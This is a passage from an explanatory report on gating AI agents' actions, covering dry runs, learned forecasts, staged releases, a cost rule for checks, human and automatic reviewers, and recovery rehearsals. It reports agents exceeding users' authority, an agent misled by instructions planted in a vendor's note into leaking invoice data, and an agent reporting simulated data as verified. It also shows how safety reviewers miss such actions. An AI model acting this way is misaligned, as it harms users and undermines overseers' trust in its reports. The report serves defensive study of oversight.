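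They argue that nobody can prove a copy includes every condition that matters, because a comparison covers only the conditions someone thought of. They make an exception for closed problems, such as adding two 8-bit numbers, where a test can cover every possible input. An office agent's work is not a closed problem, so a successful trial is strong evidence but not proof.

### Dry runs

A dry run reports what a request would change without making the changes. Terraform, which sets up cloud systems from a written description, does this with its plan command. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the tool reads the current state of the systems, compares it with the description and lists the changes needed to make them match. A reviewer who sees "1 to destroy" in a plan that should only add a server knows something is wrong.

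Terraform's plan shows some values, such as the identifier of an object that doesn't exist yet, as "known after apply". It can also list changes that never happen. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* traces one such case to data that Terraform can read only while making the changes, so it has to mark everything that depends on that data as a possible update.

A plan also can't guarantee that the cloud company will accept the changes. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) describes a correctly written file that passes the usual checks but fails during deployment because it names an outdated machine image. In *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs*, Qiu, Kon and colleagues (2024) looked for the unwritten rules behind such failures on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. One rule is that a virtual machine and its network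 card must be in the same region. They confirmed each rule by deploying one program that obeyed it and a similar one that broke it. They found more than 500 rules, and over 200 public projects that violated them. These failures matter because they can leave a system half built, and creating a single component can take hours.

A dry run is more accurate when it runs on the server that would carry out the request. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) compares a local dry run with a server-side one. The local dry run never contacts the server, so it misses any rule that only the server checks. In the server-side dry run, the server fills in default values, validates the request, applies any automatic modifications and returns the result without storing it.

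Even a dry run can have side effects. Some of the add-on programs that examine each request also keep records, such as how much of a quota is left. The server therefore rejects a dry run unless every add-on involved is declared to have no side effects during one. *KEP-576*, the Kubernetes design document, also required developers to check all the built-in programs for side effects.

The server-side dry run stops before the server stores the request, so it shows nothing that happens afterwards. In the STRATUS example, an agent switched a service to a bad image. A dry run would have accepted that change, because the fault appeared only when the program started. A trial on a copy would probably have revealed the fault.

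### A deletion that changes after its preview

Suppose an agent wants to clear out old drafts. The variable `DIR` contains the path `/reports/drafts`, and the agent previews the deletion with

`find "$DIR" -type f`

This lists 12 files, and a reviewer approves. Before the deletion runs, another script changes `DIR` to `/reports`, which holds 340 files including the drafts. The agent then runs

`find "$DIR" -type f -delete`

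The command's text is exactly what the reviewer approved, but it now deletes all 340 files. The methods differ in whether they catch this:

| Method | What happens | Are the other 328 files safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, then run the command | The preview was right when it ran but is now out of date | No |
| Trial on a copy, then run the command | The trial deletes 12 files and the real command deletes 340 | No |
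| Forecast by a language model | The model probably predicts 12, because the agent's context still contains the old path | Probably not |
| Second preview just before running | It lists 340 files | Yes, if the gate compares the two lists |
| Saved list of 12 full paths | The program deletes those 12 files and ignores `DIR` | Yes |
| Run on a branch, compare, then commit | The branch loses 340 files, so the gate discards it | Yes |

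The last two are the safest because the gate checks exactly what will take effect. Terraform offers the same protection through saved plans. Applying a saved plan performs the actions it lists, while HashiCorp warns that other changes can make an unsaved plan out of date. A program using a saved list of paths can still delete the wrong file if, for example, a colleague has since replaced one of the drafts with a finished report of the same name. Recording a fingerprint of each file's contents as well as its path would prevent this.

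The gate can also compare predictions with what actually happens while the agent works. *PreAct* (2026) describes a system that replays familiar computer tasks and checks before each action that the screen looks as expected. If it doesn't, the system stops the replay and a model works out what to do. *Kepler* (2026) describes a system for agents that play puzzle games, which makes the comparison after each action and cancels the rest of the plan if the result differs from the prediction. In the deletion example, this would stop the agent's next step but not save the files. Kepler's system also lets an action go ahead when there is no prediction to compare, so a mistaken plan can continue unnoticed.

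### Emulated tools and learned forecasts

An operator can't copy someone else's system, such as a bank's, but a language model can simulate its replies. An early example, ToolEmu (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 to imitate 36 sets of tools so that researchers could test agents on 144 risky tasks without building the tools. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it revealed to be realistic. That accuracy is useful for finding weaknesses before release, but a gate needs more because it has to predict what a particular payment will do to a particular account.

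Researchers now train models, called world models, specifically to predict what an environment will do next. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven kinds of environment, including web pages, command lines and whole operating systems. For example, it can work out the size of a program's data and predict that the program will run out of memory. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes an agent that predicts several steps ahead for each possible action, discards any action whose predicted path breaks a safety condition, and picks the best of the rest. If none is left, the agent takes no action and defers the decision.

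Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured how often such predictions exactly matched the real next state. They compared leading models of 2025, given three examples each, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B after training on recorded steps:

| Environment | Best leading model | Trained small model | Consistency over whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
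| ScienceWorld (science experiments in text) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (a simulated online shop) | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (calls to outside services) | 0% | 48.9% | Not measured |

For the last column, agents did whole tasks inside the trained model's predictions, and the researchers replayed the same actions in the real environment. They then divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' success rate when working in the real environment from the start. A value of 1 means that planning inside the predictions does not lower the success rate.

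Exact matching counts harmless differences in wording as errors, but the method still did worst on calls to outside services, which most resemble an office agent's work. In the online shop, the main difficulty was predicting search results. When Li and colleagues started the prediction from real search results, consistency for one agent rose from 56% to nearly 100%. A gate should therefore look up whatever it can safely read and use the model to predict only the rest.

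More recent figures for web pages are similar. A model in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) scored 80.8% on a test that matches predictions to the real next state, compared with 70.2% for the earlier WebWorld-8B. Its predictions were also less than a quarter as long, so a prediction doesn't need to describe the whole page.

#### How errors grow

Small error rates add up over many predictions. If the errors are independent, the trained model's 1.4% error rate in ScienceWorld gives a 13% chance of at least one error in ten steps, and its 21% error rate in WebShop gives about 90%. Consistency in WebShop is 0.67, rather than close to zero, because many of these errors don't affect the plan. But errors are seldom independent. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so a small early mistake can distort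 everything after it.

### Whether forecasts make agents safer

Li and colleagues tested forecasts on an irreversible step, the checkout in WebShop. Before buying, the agent predicted the outcome and went ahead only if it expected a good one. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 61% to 62%. Allowing 50 checks reduced GPT-4-turbo's rate to 25.6%, possibly because the repeated checks changed the context in which it chose its next actions.

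Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, ran the most thorough test so far. They gave four agents a forecast of each action's risks and had a gate block the actions that looked unsafe. The table shows the results without and with this gate. The first two measures are scores out of 100, and the last is the share of household tasks completed with confirmed safety:

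| Agent | Office work: safety | Office work: completion | Household: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate made office work safer for all four agents, but only one improved on household tasks. The gate also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) on office work and about three times as many on household tasks. Small differences in these safety scores mean little, since three sets of runs by Qwen3.5-27B without any forecast scored between 76.8 and 78.8.

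Making the forecast optional helped even less. Agents consulted it in 25% to 47% of office runs and usually changed their next action, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. A forecast can also make an agent less careful. In some runs, an agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and went ahead without checking further.

Zhao and colleagues then reversed each verdict in the forecasts for Qwen3.5-27B, so that the gate blocked actions predicted to be safe and released those predicted to be risky. The safety score rose to 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7, so the agent was probably safer mainly because it got so little done.

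They also replaced the forecasts with real trials on a copy. Safety was 84.7, almost the same as with ordinary forecasts. Each trial gave correct evidence about one action, but the agent still broke rules later in the task. Nguyen and colleagues found a similarly small effect on task success. With a tutorial but no look-ahead, an agent running Qwen3-VL-32B completed 57.4% of computer tasks. Showing it real screenshots of up to three future steps raised this to 58.0% at most. The agent often failed to recognise from the screenshots whether the task was complete. Using an explicit condition, such as a limit on deleted files, avoids this problem because ordinary code can check the trial's result against it.

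The risk forecasts themselves were also unreliable. Zhao and colleagues tested seven forecasting models on recorded runs and found that several detected far fewer risks beyond the first step, even when their overall accuracy held up. Accuracy can stay high because most actions are harmless. If five actions in 100 are risky, a model that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but misses every risk.

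A forecast can also repeat the agent's own mistake, especially if the same model chooses the action and forecasts its result. Using a different model for the forecast is a sensible precaution, but it does not solve the problem. When Gemini-3.7-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the forecasts for Qwen3.5-27B, safety rose by only three or four points, compared with eight when Qwen forecast for itself.

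### Reactions that no copy contains

A copy of a company's systems doesn't include its customers. An agent can test a price increase on a copied database and confirm that every price is right, but the test won't show how many customers will leave. Similarly, a simulation that fills every order at recorded prices won't show how a large order moves the market, or how other companies' agents respond to it.

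*DynaDrive-Bench* (2026) makes this limit explicit. Its agents plan a day of driving in a simulated city and can test up to four plans on a copy of the city. The copy includes typical traffic, service forecasts and incidents the agent already knows about, but not accidents that happen later. The agent has to run the simulation again whenever the day departs from the plan.

A model can at least consider several possible reactions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a customer service example where the model considers a range of replies before predicting one. For a safety check, the gate should test the condition against every plausible reply, because the most likely one may be harmless while another leads to a serious loss.

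### Releasing in small stages

When prediction is weak, the operator can learn from the real effect while it is still small. Krentsel and colleagues recommend four stages for new software, each of which starts only if the one before it succeeds:

1. Replay recorded work or run a simulation.
2. Run the new version on a copy of live requests, without letting it affect anyone (a shadow deployment).
3. Release it to a small group, called a canary group.
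4. Extend it gradually, with automatic health checks and a tested rollback.

The same approach works for a single large action. Suppose an agent wants to email 20,000 customers about a new contract. It could send 200 emails, wait a day and count the complaints before sending the rest. If the email contains a mistake, 200 people have seen it instead of 20,000. The shadow stage can't replace this test because it sends no emails for customers to react to.

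A small stage can miss a rare problem. If one email in 1,000 causes serious harm, there is an 82% chance that a first batch of 200 causes none (0.999²⁰⁰). The operator would need to send about 3,000 emails for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. The first group should also resemble the rest, since a batch of the newest customers won't show how the oldest ones react. The operator also needs to wait long enough before sending the rest, because complaints may arrive within a day but cancellations may not appear until the next bill.

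Some actions, such as signing a contract or deleting an account, can't be divided. Others have different effects on a small scale. Selling 100 shares may leave the price unchanged while selling a million makes it collapse, so the operator has to sell gradually larger amounts and check the price after each sale.

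## Deciding what to check, what to ask a person and what to leave to undo

Every check takes time, and an agent may take thousands of actions a day, so an operator can't check them all carefully. The right protection for each kind of action depends on how often the agent gets it wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how likely someone is to notice the mistake in time to undo it.

### A cost rule

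Checking an action before it runs is worthwhile when

*p* · *c* · [*d* · *R* + (1 − *d*) · *L*] > *k* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *B*

The table defines each symbol and gives values for two actions by an accounts agent. The values are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Payment | File edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of proposed actions that are wrong | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| *c* | Share of wrong actions that the check catches | 0.8 | 0.8 |
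| *d* | Chance that someone notices a wrong action within the undo window | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| *R* | Cost of repairing a mistake noticed in time | $50 | $1 |
| *L* | Loss from a mistake noticed too late | $20,000 | $200 |
| *k* | Cost of running the check once | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| *f* | Share of correct actions that the check blocks | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| *B* | Cost of one false block | $40 | $40 |
| | Left side: average saving per action | $16.36 | $0.02 |
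| | Right side: average cost per action | $1.24 | $1.24 |

The expression in square brackets is the average cost of a wrong action that runs. For the payment, it is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20,000 = $2,045. The check prevents this cost in 0.8% of cases (0.01 × 0.8), which saves $16.36 per payment on average. Running the check costs 5 cents and false blocks add 0.99 × 0.03 × 40 = $1.19, for a total of $1.24, so the check is clearly worthwhile.

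A mistaken file edit costs only $2.99 on average, so the check saves about 2 cents and costs $1.24. Even a check that caught every error and never blocked a good edit would save 3 cents and cost 5 cents. The operator should let the agent edit files freely and rely on undo.

All but 36 cents of the saving on payments comes from catching the one wrong payment in ten that nobody would otherwise notice in time. The operator could also reduce the loss from such payments by holding payments for longer or comparing them with bank statements every day. If these measures raised *d* above about 99.5%, the check would no longer be worth its cost.

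#### Rare disasters and correlated errors

The rule is of little use for rare disasters, because nobody knows *p* well enough. Suppose an agent has made 10,000 changes to a production system without a disaster. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. If a disaster costs $5 million, the average loss per change is between almost nothing and $1,500, so the result depends on the operator's guess at *p*. The rule also treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million as equal to a certain loss of $100, although only the first could bankrupt the company. It is safer to deny the agent any action that could cause such a loss, or to require approval for it regardless of the result.

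The rule assumes that the check catches hidden mistakes as often as obvious ones. If the check and staff tend to miss the same mistakes, the check saves less, which is hard to see from its catch rate. Suppose the check still catches 80% of wrong payments, but only ones that staff would have noticed in time anyway. Each catch then saves only the $50 repair, so the check saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 50 = $0.40 per payment, less than its cost of $1.24.

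#### When to decline instead

The rule compares checking an action with running it unchecked, but the agent can also decline to act. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) include this option in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* and point out that a check has value only if its result could change what the agent does. In their example, an agent that stored a shipping address sixty days ago can use it unchecked for routine documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

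To put numbers on this, suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is out of date, declining to ship costs $20, and a free check gives the right answer 90% of the time:

- If a wrong shipment would cost less than $40, the agent should ship without checking. Even after a warning, the chance of a wrong address is only 50%, so the expected loss is below $20.
- If it would cost between $40 and $1,640, the agent should check and follow the result.
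- If it would cost more than $1,640, the agent should decline. Even after the check confirms the address, a 1.2% chance of error remains, and the expected loss is more than $20.

The upper limit depends on how reliable the check is, so an unreliable check may be useless for the actions that matter most. In a simulated test, a gate that chose its checks this way used 34% fewer resources for verification than a fixed policy with the same information, but it still released only 44% of the proposed actions.

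### How well people catch errors

Asking a person to approve an action is also a check, and researchers have begun to measure how much it catches. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests. By August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

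The August report also describes an experiment that gives better evidence. A research company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with the agent, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

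The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than people protecting their own projects. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its automatic alternative is better. But with a catch rate of 5% after 50 requests, approval would still need to work several times better in real use to be a strong defence.

#### What the request shows

A request for approval may not contain the information a person needs to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Misled by instructions planted in a vendor's note, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how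 the agent made the file.

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of request:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
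| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information was clearly associated with fewer unsafe approvals. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helps beyond providing a full log. The adjusted difference was a 7.9-percentage-point improvement, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration.

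Even volunteers with the short description caught 45% of unsafe requests, far more than the testers in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks differed, but how often requests were unsafe may explain some of the gap. People who see a bad request every other time have a reason to keep looking, while someone who approves hundreds of harmless requests gets used to clicking "approve".

#### Asking less often

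*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. A gate that sends the reviewer five requests a day may be safer than one that sends five hundred, because routine requests use up attention the reviewer will need for dangerous ones.

People who get too many approval requests often turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both.

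An agent makes far fewer permission requests when it works in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can act freely. Anthropic reported that this cut requests by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Sorting actions by reversibility isn't enough to reduce requests, since Waghmare and Sufi's gate triggered them as often as a gate that required approval before every write.

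A system can also ask people to approve plans instead of single steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. This suggests that people read the plans, though it doesn't show that they reject the right ones. An agent may also depart from a plan after they approve it.

As users gain experience, they tend to stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, interrupting when needed. Anthropic found that people new to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching is enough when actions are slow or reversible, but nobody could have interrupted the PocketOS deletion in time.

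### Automatic reviewers

Several companies now use a second AI model to approve or block an agent's actions on the user's behalf. In Claude Code, this reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something dangerous.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer let through (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%), so their errors were correlated with the reviewer's. Because the testers mostly caught commands that the reviewer also blocked, requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

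The reviewer does worse on less obvious mistakes. In a March test by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 real cases where the company's agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so small a sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, so *c* remains quite uncertain for such cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. The false-block rate is much better established, since it comes from 10,000 ordinary tool calls, of which the reviewer blocked 0.4%.

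OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.
- After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue.
- After the other three, it stopped to ask the user.

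Without the reviewer, the user would have received 720 requests. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases because the company's traffic contains too few dangerous actions, and they warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security. Cursor reports that its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats in this mode include an interruption.

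#### When the reviewer doesn't know the rule

The companies' figures look much better than those from an outside test. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on software operations tasks. The tools' three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, and blocked between 10% and 37% of those within it. The paper found no significant evidence that the reviewers could tell the two kinds apart on these tasks.

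The two sets of results are compatible because they cover different mistakes. Anthropic's experiment used clearly dangerous commands. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the agent proposes deleting files that belong to a colleague. The command looks ordinary, and the user never said colleagues' files were off limits. Of the 143 actions that exceeded the user's authority, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output.

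The agent and the reviewer therefore made the same mistake because both lacked the same fact. Switching Codex and Qwen Code to stronger reviewers did not reduce misses. Adding a sentence such as "delete only files in the development area that belong to Alex" reduced the reviewers' miss rates from 67–92% to 8–26% and false blocks to 2–3%. When the agents received such a sentence at the start, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs.

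The samples were small, with 24 unauthorised actions for Claude Code. Yang and colleagues also derived the added sentences from the benchmark's own answers, while a real user would have to think of the right restriction. Still, spending half a minute writing down who and what a task is allowed to affect is probably more useful than spending the same time approving its individual steps.

### When to ask a person as well

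The cost rule can also show when a person's approval is worth adding to an automatic check. Suppose payments first go through the check in the table above. About 0.2% of those it releases are still wrong. A person then reviews each one with the full consequences in view, at a cost of $0.50 for about half a minute's work. If they do as well as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, they catch 75.8% of the wrong payments and refuse 14.2% of the correct ones:

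| Payment | Late loss, *L* | Saving from approval | Cost of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $20,000 | $3.20 | $6.20 |
| Large | $200,000 | $32 | $6.20 |

Asking a person to approve a payment is worthwhile only when the payment is large. Most of the cost of approval comes from correct payments that the reviewer refuses, so giving the reviewer better information could help more than speeding up their decisions.

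This calculation assumes the person's errors are independent of the automatic check's. If the person catches only 5% of what the check missed, as in Anthropic's experiment, the saving on a large payment falls to about $2, so approval isn't worthwhile there either. To avoid this, the person should use evidence that the automatic check lacked, for instance by phoning the vendor to confirm new bank details. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

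### What the EU AI Act requires

For some systems, the law will also require human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
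- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces.

The article sets no minimum undo window or required catch rate. It also leaves open how far the power to reverse an output extends to effects outside the system. For example, an employer can easily reverse an agent's rejection of a job applicant while the vacancy is open, but changing the record a week after someone else has started the job does little for the applicant. The requirement for a safe state matters because stopping an agent between two steps of a bank transfer could leave the money missing from both accounts.

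These rules don't apply yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, postponed them. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the date as 2 August 2028. An agent that only pays invoices is probably not high-risk, while one that ranks job applicants probably is.

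### What 95 failed runs suggest about undo

Relying on undo works only if someone notices the mistake and the restored agent doesn't repeat it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026), a study of 95 failed runs, gives reasons to doubt both conditions.

Evidence against the error appeared in 68 runs (72%), and the agents failed to act on it in 88% of those. In 41 runs they never mentioned the evidence, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. In one of these 19, an agent noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents responded to a problem, they usually changed the next step but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so it came back in another form.

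Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 runs, mostly because a restored agent would have repeated the error. In four runs, the error had reached shared state that restoring one agent would not change. An independent judge that read the neglected evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, and checking beliefs against the environment could have caught it in 43%. These are the study's estimates of what would have helped, since nobody reran the agents with the controls in place.

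Claude, a language model, did the annotation, and comparison with human labels gives it some support. In 59% of the 88 runs that also had human labels, Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of the decisive mistake that people had marked. An error's origin and the decisive mistake are defined slightly differently, so they would not always coincide even if both labels were right.

The tasks were mostly question answering and had no external effects, so the study can't show how often an operator could recover from a wrong payment. But it suggests that an operator estimating *d* shouldn't count on the agent to notice its own mistakes. Someone or something else has to check for them, such as an accountant who compares payments with deliveries.

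### Rehearsing recovery

The most direct way to measure *d* and *R* is to make a mistake on purpose and recover from it. Suppose an accounts agent can change vendors' bank details and the company pays its vendors every night. The undo window for a wrong account number then closes when the next payments go out.

1. Prepare the mistake. Create a test vendor whose real and "wrong" accounts both belong to the company, so that no money can be lost. Save the correct state, and tell one person who can stop the exercise but not the staff who would normally notice the error.
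2. Inject the wrong action through the agent's usual tools and credentials. Submit it to the gate first to see whether the gate catches it. If it does, record this, then let the action through anyway to test the later defences.
3. Let normal work continue. Have a colleague change the same vendor's telephone number, and another record a new invoice, so that there is later work to preserve.
4. Measure the time until someone notices, and add the time they need to begin the repair. The total has to be shorter than the undo window.
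5. Restore the correct details using only the people, credentials and backups that would be available in a real incident. Record the cost.
6. Verify the result. The bank details should be correct, and the new telephone number and invoice should still be there. Check copies of the data too, including the agent's notes.
7. Restart the agent and watch whether it repeats the mistake or sends a payment again.

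The share of rehearsals that meet the time limit in step 4 is an estimate of *d*. If staff succeed in 18 of 20 rehearsals, the estimate is 90%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Using the payment's other values from the cost rule, the check would save about $48 per payment if *d* were 70% and $5 if it were 97%. Both savings are well above the check's cost of $1.24, so 20 rehearsals would be enough to settle that decision.

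The mistakes should vary, because staff will learn to look for one they have seen before. Some should be hard to spot, such as an amount that is 5% too high, and some should follow a lost reply like those in UndoBench. Actions that nobody can reverse, such as emailing a salary list, should be rehearsed with invented data and an address that the company controls. These rehearsals can measure how fast people notice a mistake, but they can't test restoration.

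#### When to narrow permissions

A failed rehearsal doesn't always mean that the agent should lose permissions. If staff noticed too late by an hour, the company could pay vendors an hour later. But some results show that the agent can do more than anyone can repair, and the operator should reduce its authority until a repeat of the rehearsal succeeds:

| Result | Narrower permission |
|---|---|
| Nobody noticed before the undo window closed | The agent may propose the change but not make it alone |
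| The agent's credentials could also delete the backup | The agent loses all access to backups |
| Restoring the data erased colleagues' later work | The agent may change only records that can be restored one at a time |
| The restored agent repeated the payment | The agent loses access to payments until its idempotency keys survive a restore |
| The agent made more changes than staff could repair | A limit on changes per hour |

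The last limit follows from the detection time. If staff take six hours to notice a problem and the agent makes 100 changes an hour, they may have 600 changes to examine. If they can repair only 60 in a day, the agent should make no more than ten an hour.

Narrowing an agent's permissions can also be temporary and automatic. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists narrowing as one of six responses beyond allowing or blocking an action. The others are pausing, escalating to a person, modifying, deferring and rolling back. For instance, if the one accountant who reliably notices wrong bank details goes on holiday, the agent could lose permission to change bank details until the accountant returns.
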